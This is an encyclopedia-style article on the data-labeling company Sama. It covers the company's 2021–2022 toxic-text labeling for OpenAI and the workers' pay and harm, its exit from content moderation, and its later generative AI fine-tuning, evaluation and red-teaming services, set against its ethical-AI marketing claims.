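# Sama's generative AI fine-tuning and evaluation services, 2023–2026

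## The OpenAI labeling work and Sama's exit from content moderation, 2021–2023

Sama, called Samasource until 2021, was a San Francisco company that prepared data for developers of artificial intelligence, mostly with workers in Kenya and Uganda. Leila Janah founded it as a nonprofit in 2008. Companies in rich countries were already sending routine digital work to cheaper places, and Janah wanted some of it to go to the very poor because she believed a steady wage would help them more than aid. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) describes how she worked with the Rockefeller Foundation on the theory behind this model, called impact sourcing. Sama later became a for-profit company. Janah died in 2020, and Wendy Gonzalez led the company afterwards. Its East African offices were in Nairobi and in the Ugandan cities of Gulu and Kampala. Fairwork (2025), a research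 project that scores employers on working conditions, counted over 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Sama advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company, and much of the criticism it received was about that claim. In November 2026 it announced that it was liquidating.

### The kinds of work involved

Sama mostly sold data annotation, or data labeling, in which people attach labels, descriptions or corrections to text, images or video so that a model can learn from them. A worker might mark the people and vehicles in a street scene for a developer of self-driving cars. Content moderators, by contrast, review posts on a live platform and decide whether they break its rules. Their decisions directly affect what users have published, while an annotator's decisions take effect later, through any model trained on the dataset.

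The distinction between annotators and moderators doesn't depend on how unpleasant the material is. The people who labeled text for OpenAI were annotators by this definition, but they read descriptions of the kinds of abuse that Sama's moderators saw in Facebook videos. Some of these annotators later worked to set up a union of content moderators.

Generative models produce text or images. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing one further on example prompts paired with good answers. Human feedback means people's ratings or rankings of a model's outputs, which the developer uses to train or correct it. Model evaluation, which Sama also calls model validation, means checking outputs against set criteria. Sama's *Build & Launch Gen AI Quickly Responsibly Accurately* describes a job in which staff checked that generated product images contained no stray text or logos. Red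 teaming means deliberately testing a model to find unsafe, biased or otherwise faulty behavior before users do.

### What the workers labeled, and what the labels were for

The main account of the OpenAI work is Billy Perrigo's investigation for TIME, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four anonymous workers. It reports that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks because it had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, far too many for people to clean by hand. To train a second model to recognize such text, OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages in November 2021, some of them graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, bestiality, murder, suicide, torture and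 incest. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Sama's workers contributed to a detection tool that the company eventually built into ChatGPT, and that their work also helped remove toxic text from training data.

To build a filter of this kind, people read passages and assign each one to a category, and the developer trains a model until its scores agree with their labels. The model can then score text that nobody has read. Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI described one such system in August 2022 in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They took a small GPT model and replaced its final layer with eight separate outputs, one for each kind of content they wanted to catch. Five outputs covered broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three covered severe forms, such as sexual content involving minors.

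The OpenAI paper does not name a labeling vendor, so its connection to Sama is an inference, though a fairly strong one. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Richard Mathenge, who led one of the Sama teams, recalls sorting text into categories that included child sexual abuse material, erotic content, illegal content and nonsexual content. These are nearly identical to the paper's grades of sexual content. TheWrap loosely calls this work reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Mathenge's team was categorizing passages, and neither TheWrap nor Perrigo describes the workers rating a chatbot's answers.

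The paper reports that only 3.4% of passages drawn at random from the text passing through OpenAI's products received any undesired label. When the researchers used the current version of the filter to select passages it rated as likely to be undesired or classified with low confidence, the share rose to about 40%. This selection makes each hour of labeling far more useful to the developer, but it also exposes annotators to undesired text in about two passages out of five instead of one in thirty. The concentration at Sama may well have been higher, since each team there worked on a single subject.

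Markov and colleagues also found that vague instructions make annotators rely on their own judgment and label inconsistently, and they held regular sessions to settle ambiguous cases. Perrigo found one such case in the Sama documents. In early March 2022, a worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence. The story opens with a rape, but the victim later appears to reciprocate. The document contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

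### Pay, workload and counseling

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, to label text about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers did the labeling in three teams. The contracts were small compared with Sama's contract to moderate content for Meta, which was worth $3.9 million in 2022.

Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Most of the workers were agents, the most junior grade, with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month. They also received a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculated that agents took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, while the quality analysts who checked their labels could earn up to $2. Sama disputed this and gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax, but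 would not say which roles earned the higher amounts. Its lowest figure is slightly below the $1.52 an hour that Perrigo gives as the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time, but the comparison is rough because minimum wages are normally stated before tax. In TheWrap, Mathenge recalled the pay as about $1 an hour and sometimes less.

The gap between $12.50 and $2 an hour became the best-known fact about the project, but accounts differ on what the $12.50 was. Citizen Digital's *Kenyans who trained OpenAI models decry low pay, poor working conditions*, summarizing a later broadcast by the American television program 60 Minutes, says Sama and OpenAI agreed that the workers themselves would receive it. OpenAI also told TheWrap that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. The contracts as Perrigo describes them set a price for Sama's service, and Sama said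 the rate covered "all costs, like infrastructure expenses", along with salaries and benefits for the labelers, quality analysts and team leaders. That arrangement is normal in outsourcing, but the price was still six to nine times the take-home wage, and Sama gave no breakdown of the difference.

The workload is disputed. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, with passages ranging from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama said the number was 70. Over nine hours without a break, the workers' figures allow roughly two to four minutes per passage, and Sama's allows nearly eight. Perrigo cites no document for either count. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets.

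All four of Perrigo's interviewees described lasting mental harm. One said he had recurring visions after reading a description of bestiality committed in front of a child, and called the work "torture". Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on Mathenge's team, told TheWrap that he had suffered insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and that his marriage had ended. Workers were entitled to counseling, but the four said that sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to produce. Two said that Sama offered them only group sessions, and one said that managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Mathenge thought the counselor was unqualified. Sama called it "incorrect" that only group sessions were available, and said that workers could see licensed therapists, alone or in groups, at any time. In a separate defense of its record, Sama (2022) made more detailed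 claims about counseling and about paying three times the Kenyan minimum wage, but those claims concern its content moderators, not the OpenAI teams.

OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It said it had understood that Sama offered individual counseling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material and let them refuse any task without penalty. The August 2022 paper contains similar assurances that counselors vet annotators before they opt in and that annotators may opt out at any point. In the paper, too, OpenAI relies on its vendors to provide the care. Neither the paper nor the statements to journalists mention OpenAI checking, during the labeling, whether workers in Nairobi could use these protections in practice. A spokesperson did tell TheWrap that OpenAI had asked Sama for more information about conditions, and that Sama then replied that it was leaving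 content moderation.

### The image pilot and the early end of the contracts

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for a second OpenAI project, to collect sexual and violent images. The project's purpose is unclear. OpenAI said only that labeling harmful images was a necessary step in making its tools safer, and Perrigo judged the work unrelated to ChatGPT. According to a billing document, Sama delivered 1,400 sample images for $787.50. The document lists some under "C4", OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse, and others under codes for rape, bestiality and graphic violence. Some of the images were of kinds that are illegal to possess in the United States.

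The companies gave different accounts of how this happened. Sama said that its agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering some illegal categories only after the work had begun. Its East African team then complained to the executives, who stopped the pilot at once and gave notice that they would end all the remaining OpenAI projects. Sama also said that it had dismissed the people who accepted the request without properly vetting it. OpenAI said that it had never wanted images in the C4 category and blamed a miscommunication. It added that it had not opened the files and so could not confirm their contents.

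Sama delivered its last batch of labeled text in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Because the work ended early, OpenAI did not pay the full $200,000. It said the partnership was worth about $150,000. The cancellation was a mixed relief for the workers. Sama's human resources staff told them in late February that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content, and some replied that they needed the job to provide for their families. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

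All four of Perrigo's interviewees said managers also told them that TIME's investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook, published on 14 February 2022, had prompted the decision. Three days after it appeared, Gonzalez wrote to senior executives, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work." The message fits the workers' account well but does not refute Sama's, since the image pilot was also under way that month. Both the article and the pilot may have influenced the executives.

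### The announcement of 10 January 2023

Nearly a year later, on 10 January 2023, Sama announced that in March it would end both content moderation and natural language processing, meaning work on written and spoken language. It would concentrate "solely" on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images and video, and aimed to become "the number one provider of computer vision data annotation". Sama explained that "the current economic climate requires more efficient and streamlined business operations". TIME quoted the statement at length, and Hypertext's *Sama quits the content moderation game, fires 3% of staff* attributes it to Gonzalez. Before the end of 2023, Sama was selling services for language models again.

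The cuts fell mostly on Nairobi. Sama said they affected about 3% of its staff. The news site Context put the number at about 200 employees, as did a Financial Times report included in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2023). Together, these figures imply a workforce of well over 6,000, which is hard to reconcile with the "over 3,000 people" that Gonzalez cited in Axios' *Sama's wins and losses training AI in Africa* (2023) that October. Sama may have used a wider count of staff for the percentage. The figure of 200 jobs is safer to use.

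Sama offered severance pay and twelve months of wellbeing support. When the first reports of a wrongful-termination suit appeared in March, Sama (2023) replied in a post by Gonzalez that it had announced the decision at a town hall in January, held consultation sessions with employees and followed Kenyan law throughout. The last moderation contract ended on 31 March.

Some 1,500 Sama staff were to continue labeling data for Meta after the moderators left, according to the Financial Times. Sama had first labeled data for Meta in 2017 and took on moderation within two years, a step Gonzalez later said she regretted. Moderation, which Sama said made up less than 4% of its business, had brought it a lawsuit and a great deal of bad publicity. Cori Crider of Foxglove, a legal campaign group that supported the suit, told TIME that the decision was really Meta's and that it came "just as Facebook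 moderators were organizing for better conditions". Meta said that it respected Sama's decision.

Sama announced its exit eight days before Perrigo's article on the OpenAI work came out on 18 January 2023, so the announcement could not have been a reaction to the scandal that followed the article. Gonzalez had decided to wind down the OpenAI contracts in February 2022, and Sama delivered the last labels that March. TIME's earlier article, on the Facebook moderators, may have contributed to the exit. In a statement that Perrigo quotes, Sama said it had "spent the past year working with clients" to move them off language and moderation work. If so, the withdrawal began in early 2022, around the time of the Facebook article and the OpenAI cancellation, and the economic climate of January 2023 can only partly explain it.

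## The services Sama sold to developers of generative AI, 2023–2025

Sama launched its first product for generative AI, Sama GenAI, on 3 October 2023, less than nine months after promising to work "solely" on computer vision. Axios reported the launch the same day. A client supplied a model's outputs and the data behind them. Sama's annotators and software looked for errors and for gaps in the data, and the client received corrections and new training examples. Duncan Curtis, who ran product development at Sama, said that generative models are "extremely confident" even when they shouldn't be, and that Sama could find those cases and supply data to correct them.

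The launch had one named client, Synthesis AI, which made artificial images and video of people for training computer vision systems. Sama's annotators checked the apparent age, gender and ethnicity of the people in them. For example, if Synthesis AI tried to generate a woman in her sixties, an annotator had to confirm that the picture looked like one. Although a generative model had made the pictures, the task was similar to image work the annotators already knew.

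Sama also said that its data had "powered" two leading generative models. It did not name them, say whether they produced text or images, or describe its share of the work. Sama might have been counting its toxic-text labeling for OpenAI as work on one of them, but that is a guess.

### What annotators did with a model's answers

According to Sama's service page *Tailor Existing Models with Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a text project starts with a consultation about the tone, terminology and factual knowledge the client wants. Annotators then write prompts and good answers, the client reviews a first set, and both sides adjust the instructions if necessary. Sama says on its data-creation page that annotators then enlarge the set by writing variations on the prompts, with help from the company's own models.

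For evaluation, the client connects its model to Sama's platform, and annotators check prompts and responses against criteria such as accuracy and coherence. According to Sama's *Launch Models Up to 3x Faster*, they also rewrite faulty prompts and responses as new training data, which could be used in the next round of fine-tuning.

Suppose a customer asks a retailer's chatbot about returning opened headphones after three weeks. The store takes back opened electronics only within 14 days, but the chatbot answers, "Yes, you can return any item within 30 days for a full refund."

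- **Fine-tuning data:** An annotator rewrites the answer as "Sorry, you can return opened headphones only within 14 days for a full refund." The question and the new answer become one training example.
- **Human feedback:** The annotator compares the original answer with a second one from the model, ranks the second higher and notes why.
- **Evaluation:** The annotator scores the original against set criteria, perhaps with full marks for tone and none for accuracy. Over several hundred answers, the retailer learns how often its chatbot misstates the policy.

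Sama's *Writing*, a manual page updated in March 2026, explains how the company measures a rewrite. The software divides the number of words inserted and deleted by the sum of that number and the original's word count. In the headphones example, the annotator deleted four words and inserted five, and the original had 13, so the change is 9 ÷ (9 + 13), or 41%. The percentage doesn't reflect how important an edit is. Replacing "30" with "14" would have corrected the deadline with a change of only 13%. Reviewers therefore grade errors separately, from informational to critical, and each error lowers the answer's score. The client receives a structured file that links every answer to its prompt.

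### Red teaming

Sama launched Sama Red Team on 10 April 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Sama launches Red Team service to enhance AI model safety and reliability*, 2024). The client provided access to a model and described how it should behave. Machine learning engineers, applied scientists and human-AI interaction designers tested the model, and Sama's regular annotators could expand the tests.

The testers looked for discriminatory or offensive output, leaks of private data, dangers to public safety, and unlawful behavior such as copyright infringement. After an initial assessment, they tried a set of prompts, judged the responses, and revised the prompts to probe any weaknesses. Clients followed the work and received reports through SamaHub, the company's online workspace. They then had to fix the faults themselves or buy further training data. When Sama launched the service, it named no clients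 and gave no results from earlier tests.

### Links to other companies' models

Sama (2024) announced on 13 August that its platform could connect to models from Mistral, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks. It already had links to Cohere, Anthropic, OpenAI and Inflection. Through these links, the platform collects a model's answers and sends back the annotators' work. Sama said the links reduced the risk of exposing data and could cut several weeks from the start of a project.

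The links also supported checks on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them to write its answer. In the headphones example, the chatbot might have retrieved the wrong returns policy, or retrieved the right one and misinterpreted it. The client needs to know which happened because the two errors need different fixes.

Google appears in the announcement's subtitle but not in its list of model providers. TechTarget's *Sama responds to AI data labeling criticism* reported that in January 2024 Sama connected its platform to cloud storage from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That connection gave Sama access to clients' stored data, which is different from a link to Google's models.

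The providers listed were not necessarily Sama's clients. A retailer could build a chatbot on an OpenAI model and hire Sama to check it without OpenAI's involvement. The OpenAI link is therefore not evidence that OpenAI and Sama had resumed their earlier relationship.

### Training annotators and automating their work

Sama next launched a system for training its own staff, introducing it across the company on 18 September (Sama, 2024). The client or a trainer supplies verified "gold" answers to a set of practice tasks. Trainees do the same tasks, and software compares their work with the gold answers and shows them where to improve. They can also ask for hints, such as a brief look at the correct shape. The client receives no separate product, but Sama said that the system cut the time between signing a contract and starting work by up to half.

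Sama also reported that trainees' "shape accuracy" rose by 15% and "tag accuracy" by 16% compared with its older training. These terms suit image annotation, where people outline objects and label them. Sama did not give the starting accuracy or say whether the increases were percentages or percentage points. It also recommended the system for generative AI, but an answer key is less useful there because a question put to a chatbot may have many good answers.

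Sama launched Sama Automate on 3 April 2025 (Sama, 2025). A client supplies unlabeled data and can add its own model to the process. Software labels the common cases, people spend more of their time on the rare ones, and the client receives a labeled dataset. In October, Sama added Smart Review, which reduced checking by its own reviewers (Sama, 2025). They had been checking every task on some projects, and in pilots Sama cut this to about 10% of tasks.

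Bulk Annotation followed on 19 November. Sama (2025) described software that sorts a client's items into groups of duplicates, variants and near-matches. An annotator labels a group once, and the software applies that label to every item in it. This suits a shop that sells one shirt in twelve colors. Sama also offered it for checking language models' outputs, where near-matches are riskier. Two chatbot answers may differ only in the number of days allowed for a return, and one of them may be wrong. Reviewers can also check whole groups instead of individual items, so they could miss the same mistake many times.

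### Clients for the language services

Sama did not name the clients for its language-model work in these announcements, and its case studies identify them only by size and industry. The most detailed, *How a Fortune 500 Tech Leader Accelerated Gen AI Model Performance*, describes a company known for content-sharing apps that wanted better models for the North American market. Annotators corrected the model's video captions, for example when it described an object that was not in the frame. They also reviewed a language model's conversations, rewrote unclear prompts, explained which responses they preferred and adapted answers to North American colloquialisms. Gonzalez had told Axios that 98% of the company was in East Africa, so Kenyan and Ugandan staff probably did much of this work. Annepeace Alwala, Sama's vice president for service delivery, said subjectivity was the biggest challenge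 in such projects.

Another client was a Fortune 100 technology company with an AI-assisted search service. According to Sama's *Gen AI Prompt & Output Evaluation For Search Algorithms*, annotators compared answers with reliable websites, checked that they followed the client's policies and judged whether they helped the user. Sama said in a separate summary that annotators rewrote inaccurate prompts and responses for use as fine-tuning data. It claimed "measurable gains" in search accuracy and user satisfaction, but gave no measurements.

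Of the three case studies on Sama's main generative AI page, only the search project involves text. The other two involve product images and advertising backgrounds. The named customers who praise Sama on the page mostly describe image work, and the one from Google is a computer vision researcher. Sama advertised elsewhere that "40% of FAANG companies" trusted it. That means two of the five companies (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google), but Sama did not specify in the slogan which services they bought.

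The case studies are specific enough to make it likely that Sama did language work for at least two large companies. However, they are marketing material about anonymous clients and do not show how much revenue the work brought in.

### First-batch acceptance

Sama's most advertised quality figure was its first-batch acceptance rate, the share of first deliveries that clients accept, which predates its language services. When Sama launched a new version of its platform in mid-2023, it claimed 99% client acceptance for work on images, video and point clouds (three-dimensional scans), at up to 10 billion "annotation points" a month. Sama later claimed 99% "across 10B points per month" on its fine-tuning page, so it seems to have reused a computer vision figure on a page about language models.

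In press releases from April 2024 onward, Sama usually gave its acceptance rate as 98%, though the release about the training system gave both 98% and 99%. The only rate Sama gave for a particular language client was 95%, for the content-sharing company's project. If all these figures measure the same thing, that client rejected work at least two and a half times as often as Sama's average client.

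A batch can pass with errors in it. Sama's *Sampling Portal*, another page of the manual, gives the example of a project manager who randomly selects 10% of a week's tasks and finds minor mistakes. The manager approves the whole batch because its overall quality meets the level in the contract. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 chatbot answers and the contract requires 95% to be correct. A reviewer who checks 100 and finds four bad ones would approve the batch, although about 40 of the 1,000 answers are probably wrong. If every batch were like this one, Sama could report 100% acceptance with an error rate of 4%.

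Even the 4% would be uncertain, since four errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, a paper on Apple's machine learning research site, also distinguishes deciding whether to accept a batch from estimating its error rate. Acceptance decisions can need samples up to 50% smaller for the same statistical guarantees. Acceptance sampling is a sensible way to control quality, but the resulting figure should not be read as accuracy.

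Sama calculated the rate itself and did not publish the quality levels in its contracts or the number of batches. One outside opinion supports the rate. A product manager at Precision AI, a client whose models work with images of plants, put Sama's "accuracy rate" at 99%, but this testimonial is about image work, not written answers.

The rate also leaves out corrections that workers make before delivery. Workers told Fairwork that fixing rejected tasks and meeting targets could fall outside their paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count this work as paid time. Before the change, workers may not have been paid for some of the corrections they made before delivery.

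### Speed, staff numbers and an award

Sama said that Automate had reduced annotation time by 40% in "early implementations" while meeting the quality levels in its contracts. It did not say how many projects this covered, what kind of data they used or how long the work had taken before. It also aimed to reduce the effort by a further factor of ten before the end of 2025. If both figures apply to the same work, a job that once took 100 hours would take six. Sama did not mention this goal in its Smart Review or Bulk Annotation announcements that fall, so it is unclear whether the company met it.

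The Bulk Annotation figures also came from Sama's own pilots. Sama reported up to 80% more throughput, or about 44% less time per item, and up to 25% fewer inconsistencies. These figures are the best results, not typical ones, and more consistent annotations are not necessarily more accurate. For Smart Review, Sama reported quality scores above 95% but did not explain how it calculated them.

Sama's staff numbers are unclear. The press release for the GenAI launch claimed "over 5,000 data experts", but Gonzalez told Axios the same day that Sama had just over 3,000 people. Sama had recently announced that it would hire and train 2,000 young people and women. The Star (2023) covered the plan on 8 September, and Business Now's *Sama to offer artificial intelligence training to 2,000 youth, women* specified that they would work on computer vision. The existing staff and planned hires would total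 just over 5,000, though Sama never presented the figure that way.

The Red Team announcement mentioned more than 4,000 annotators in one paragraph and more than 5,000 data experts in another. Sama still used the larger number in April 2025, but Fairwork's assessment that year found only about 3,300 workers in East Africa, plus 1% of the workforce through a contractor in India. Fairwork's figure is more credible for 2025. None of these totals shows how many people worked on generative AI. Sama (2024) announced part-time generative AI jobs for University of Nairobi students and faculty on 19 July but did not make clear how many people it would hire.

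On 26 June 2024, Sama announced that the AI Breakthrough Awards had named it the year's "Best AI Model Validation Solution" (Sama, 2024). The award shows that Sama had some standing in its industry, but it does not replace published test results.

### The return to language work

The October 2023 launch was still fairly consistent with Sama's January 2023 promise to give up language work. Sama continued to describe itself as a computer vision company, and its named client needed people to look at pictures. Gonzalez told Axios on the day of the launch that Sama had chosen computer vision because the technology was much less mature than language processing and human judgment was critical to it. She named lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as the company's next area of growth.

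By April 2024 Sama was selling the ranking and rewriting of language models' answers. This is natural language processing by any ordinary definition, so the promise no longer held. In August Sama added "generative AI and large language models" to its standard company description. By July 2026 it also used the older term on its home page, *Get Quality Data for High-Performance AI*, which offered data for "computer vision, NLP, and multimodal AI".

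Sama's product announcements did not mention its January 2023 decision to give up language work or explain why it had changed course. The most likely reason is that developers of language models wanted people to write, rank and check text, and Sama already had trained staff, software and large clients. Gonzalez came closest to an explanation in early 2024, when she told TechTarget that a person has to check whether a model is interpreting data as expected and flag cases where it isn't. That is a reason for clients to buy the service, but it does not explain Sama's change of course, because it was just as true in January 2023.

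## What Sama said about safe AI, and how journalists compared it with the OpenAI work

Sama presented human review as a way to make AI more ethical as well as more accurate. Its marketing claimed that human reviewers make models safer and less biased, that its data handling meets clients' security and legal needs, and that living wages and benefits make the AI supply chain ethical. These claims need different evidence, because a company could underpay its annotators and still remove bias from a chatbot, or pay them well and still lose a client's data.

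### Human checking and safer models

In August 2024, when it announced the links to other companies' models, Sama said that its annotators provided "critical feedback loops" from the creation of training data to the evaluation of the finished model, and that this helped clients develop models "in a more responsible way". In a post on its website about red teaming, Sama said that testers would act as adversaries, mimic cyberattacks and "trick" a model so that the client could correct it before launch.

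The reasoning is sound, since developers cannot fix faults that nobody has noticed. The best evidence that Sama's workers made a model safer comes from the OpenAI contracts. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the workers' labels contributed to the detector in ChatGPT, which had more than a million users within a week of its release. Sama did not cite this work in the August 2024 announcement, and named OpenAI there only as a company whose models its platform could access.

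Sama's announcements and case studies contain no comparable evidence for the newer services. A good test would measure how often a model gave harmful or biased answers before and after Sama's work, on prompts that the annotators had not seen. Red teaming can find real faults, but it cannot replace this test, because a model may still fail on prompts the testers did not try.

Another weakness in the claim about bias is that clients decide what annotators look for. Sama promised to check that models behaved according to "the client's specific parameters", which may be crude. For example, former Sama worker Naftali Wambalo told the American television program 60 Minutes in 2024 that he had labeled faces as white, black or Asian by their color, according to Rev's transcript, *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*. A model trained on such labels learns the client's racial categories, even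 if annotators apply them carefully.

Working conditions may also affect the quality of the checking, which works only if people notice doubtful cases and report them. An image annotator told Fairwork that a shift left her feeling as if her brain "has been locked in a tiny container", and other workers said they were afraid to raise problems. Fairwork did not measure whether tired or frightened annotators made more mistakes.

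### Data security and legal compliance

Duncan Curtis said the new links sent data "directly to our dedicated workforce in secure facilities". Sama also said it complied with "key regulatory directives" and could help its customers do the same.

A company can control data more easily in its own offices than in workers' homes. Remotasks, a website run by Sama's competitor Scale AI, let people in Kenya sign up and work remotely, according to Rev's transcript. However, Sama's announcement did not say which legal directives it meant or name an outside auditor.

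Sama's legal safeguards had already failed once, when its staff collected illegal pictures in the 2022 image pilot for OpenAI. Sama told Perrigo that it had since introduced new vetting policies and "guardrails" for sales. That is a reasonable response, but Sama gave no details.

Fairwork found that Sama's consent form for workers allowed broad sharing of their personal data with third parties and implied that refusing could affect their employment. Sama revised the form during the 2025 assessment. Its privacy practices were weaker than its marketing suggested, though this doesn't show that it mishandled clients' data.

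Annotators can see the data they label even when a secure system protects a client's data from outsiders. The people shown in that data may not know that someone in Nairobi is looking at them, a problem that came up in 2026 in reports about Meta's smart glasses.

### The living wage and the randomized trial

In the August 2024 announcement, Sama said its "focus on paying a living wage" and its benefits helped promote "a more ethical AI supply chain". It also said it had helped more than 65,000 people lift themselves out of poverty, and that a randomized trial led by MIT had "validated its training and employment program".

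The trial is the strongest evidence for any of Sama's claims. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama’s Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 applicants to a free course in digital skills, which took five hours a day for ten days. They randomly divided the applicants into three groups:

- **Control (281 people):** They received neither the course nor a job referral.
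- **Training only (286 people):** They could take the course but could not apply for jobs at Sama.
- **Training and referral (548 people):** They could take the course, and Sama considered them for jobs if they passed its usual interviews.

The applicants were 24 years old on average, and about 60% were unemployed. Interviewers surveyed them by phone after about 16 months and again about two and a half years after the start.

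By the last survey, the group with training and a referral earned 37% more than the control group, or about 5,000 Kenyan shillings a month above the control group's 13,400. Its unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The earnings gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. These averages include everyone with a referral, but only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so the gain for the people Sama hired was probably about twice as large.

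Much of the 37% gain in earnings came from having more work. The referral group worked 22% more hours a week than the control group, so its average earnings per hour were only about 12% higher. Extra hours are a real benefit to people who would otherwise be unemployed, but the 37% doesn't measure how much more Sama paid than other employers for the same work.

Training alone produced no clear gain. People who received only training earned 15% more than the control group at the end, but the true effect could be anything from a 10% loss to a 40% gain. At the first survey, they were doing slightly worse than the control group. Atkin and colleagues suggest that the course raised hopes of a technical job without offering a way to get one, and that some graduates stayed unemployed while they waited. Men later took other work and recovered, but women did not.

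The word "validated" is therefore fair for training combined with a likely job, but not for the training alone. A Forbes article linked from Innovations for Poverty Action's *Forbes Covers IPA Study on Training and Tech Jobs Program in Kenya* (2021) made the broader claim that Sama "validates its ethical AI supply chain" through the trial. The researchers compared people who had a chance of a job at Sama with people who did not. This did not test whether the supply chain was ethical, since a job can improve someone's life without meeting any particular ethical standard.

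The trial also ended before Sama began labeling text for OpenAI in late 2021; Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* dates it to 2016–2020. Sama had taken on moderation for Facebook by the end of that period, but Atkin and colleagues describe the trial's jobs as tagging images, classifying data and similar tasks. Life satisfaction in the referral group rose by half a point on a 0-to-10 scale, but the researchers did not study generative AI work or the psychological effects of reading abusive text.

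Sama's claim to pay a living wage has weaker support. It said it used the Anker method, which estimates what a worker and their family need for a decent life in a particular place. For Kenya in 2022, this was 27,469 shillings a month. In spring 2023, an annotator showed Muldoon and colleagues a payslip with a base salary of 23,805 shillings, about 13% less. The lowest-paid Ugandan workers they interviewed also reported base salaries below Sama's figure. A senior manager replied that everyone reached the benchmark once benefits and bonuses were included. Another employee said the company liked to use its flexibility to "maybe pay a little bit below". However, workers with experience elsewhere called Sama one of the better employers in the industry, and a manager put its wages 10–15% above the market rate.

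Sama invited Fairwork to assess it, and in 2023 Fairwork initially gave the company zero out of ten. The score rose to five after Sama made or promised 24 changes, then fell to three in the assessment published in December 2025. Fairwork had counted promises toward the 2023 score, but in 2025 it counted them only if they had led to concrete improvements, and it could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 changes. The lower score therefore does not necessarily mean that conditions got worse.

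Fairwork did not give Sama the point for a living wage in 2025, although Sama had raised its minimum salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings that August. Fairwork found that Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding dependents, usually a large expense for poor households. Workers on fixed-term contracts had paid leave and private health insurance, but casual workers did not get the same benefits. Workers "on the bench", waiting for a new contract, received neither wages nor benefits.

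Sama refused to let Fairwork visit its sites or survey the whole workforce. Fairwork instead interviewed 32 workers it found through unions, other contacts and social media, so the sample may have overrepresented people with complaints. Sama responded to the assessment with another 22 changes or promises, including safeguards to keep complaints from affecting contract renewals.

The trial and Fairwork's findings are compatible, because a job at Sama could be far better than unemployment and still not pay enough to support a family.

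### Gonzalez's regret over content moderation

In August 2023, Gonzalez told the BBC that she regretted taking on moderation for Facebook, according to Digital Watch's *Outsourcing firm Sama regrets moderating disturbing Facebook content in East Africa*. By then, former moderators were suing Sama over distress caused by videos of beheadings and suicides. Gonzalez acknowledged a misjudgment and said that Sama would move away from moderating harmful content.

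Sama had already left moderation in March, so the statement ruled out a return, but Sama gave up no current business. The statement left open whether Sama would label text for another developer's toxic-text filter. The OpenAI workers were annotators, so a narrow ban on moderation would not have covered them. Sama probably meant to avoid such work too, since its managers had told those workers in 2022 that the company no longer wanted to expose them to disturbing content.

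Red teaming, which Sama began selling the following April, is harder to classify because testers try to make a model produce harmful output, and someone has to read that output when they succeed.

### How journalists covered the old and new work

Trade publications mostly covered the Red Team launch in Sama's own words. Sama called the service "one of the first specifically designed for generative AI and large language models". Two Kenyan articles, TechArena's *Sama to Offer Complete Red Teaming Solution for Generative AI* (2024) and TechTrendsKE's *Sama unveils AI safety-centered ‘red teaming solution’ for gen AI and LLMs*, repeated that description and the text around it almost word for word. IT News Africa (2024) and SiliconANGLE paraphrased it closely. VentureBeat was a little more cautious, writing that the company "claims" the service will address ethical and safety concerns.

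None of these publications mentioned in their opening paragraphs that OpenAI had already paid for labeling in Sama's Nairobi offices to make a language model safer. The blog Tech-ish named OpenAI near the top of its article, but only as the maker of GPT. TechTarget, by contrast, described the newer services in an early 2024 article on Sama with a headline about criticism of the company's data labeling.

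Reporters who wrote about the OpenAI work seldom mentioned the newer services. Perrigo contrasted Sama's "ethical AI" marketing with the workers' pay and distress, but he wrote nine months before Sama launched its first generative AI product. Other outlets soon repeated his findings, including BigDATAwire in *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health* included Sama's reply about the workload, but also the claim that the workers had stayed far past their assigned hours, which Perrigo did not report.

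In November 2024, 60 Minutes broadcast CBS News' *Training AI takes heavy toll on Kenyans working for $2 an hour*. The program did not mention the generative AI services that Sama had by then been selling for over a year, although it called data workers "humans in the loop", close to the term in Sama's marketing. It described the disputed projects for Meta and OpenAI as work that Sama "has terminated".

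The program also blurred the two clients' projects. Wambalo said he had looked at killings, suicides and child abuse for eight hours a day to train AI to recognize such material, but the program did not identify the client. Apart from the image pilot, the OpenAI work that Perrigo described involved text. Another worker expected a translation job but had to review footage of dismembered bodies, which sounds more like moderation for Facebook.

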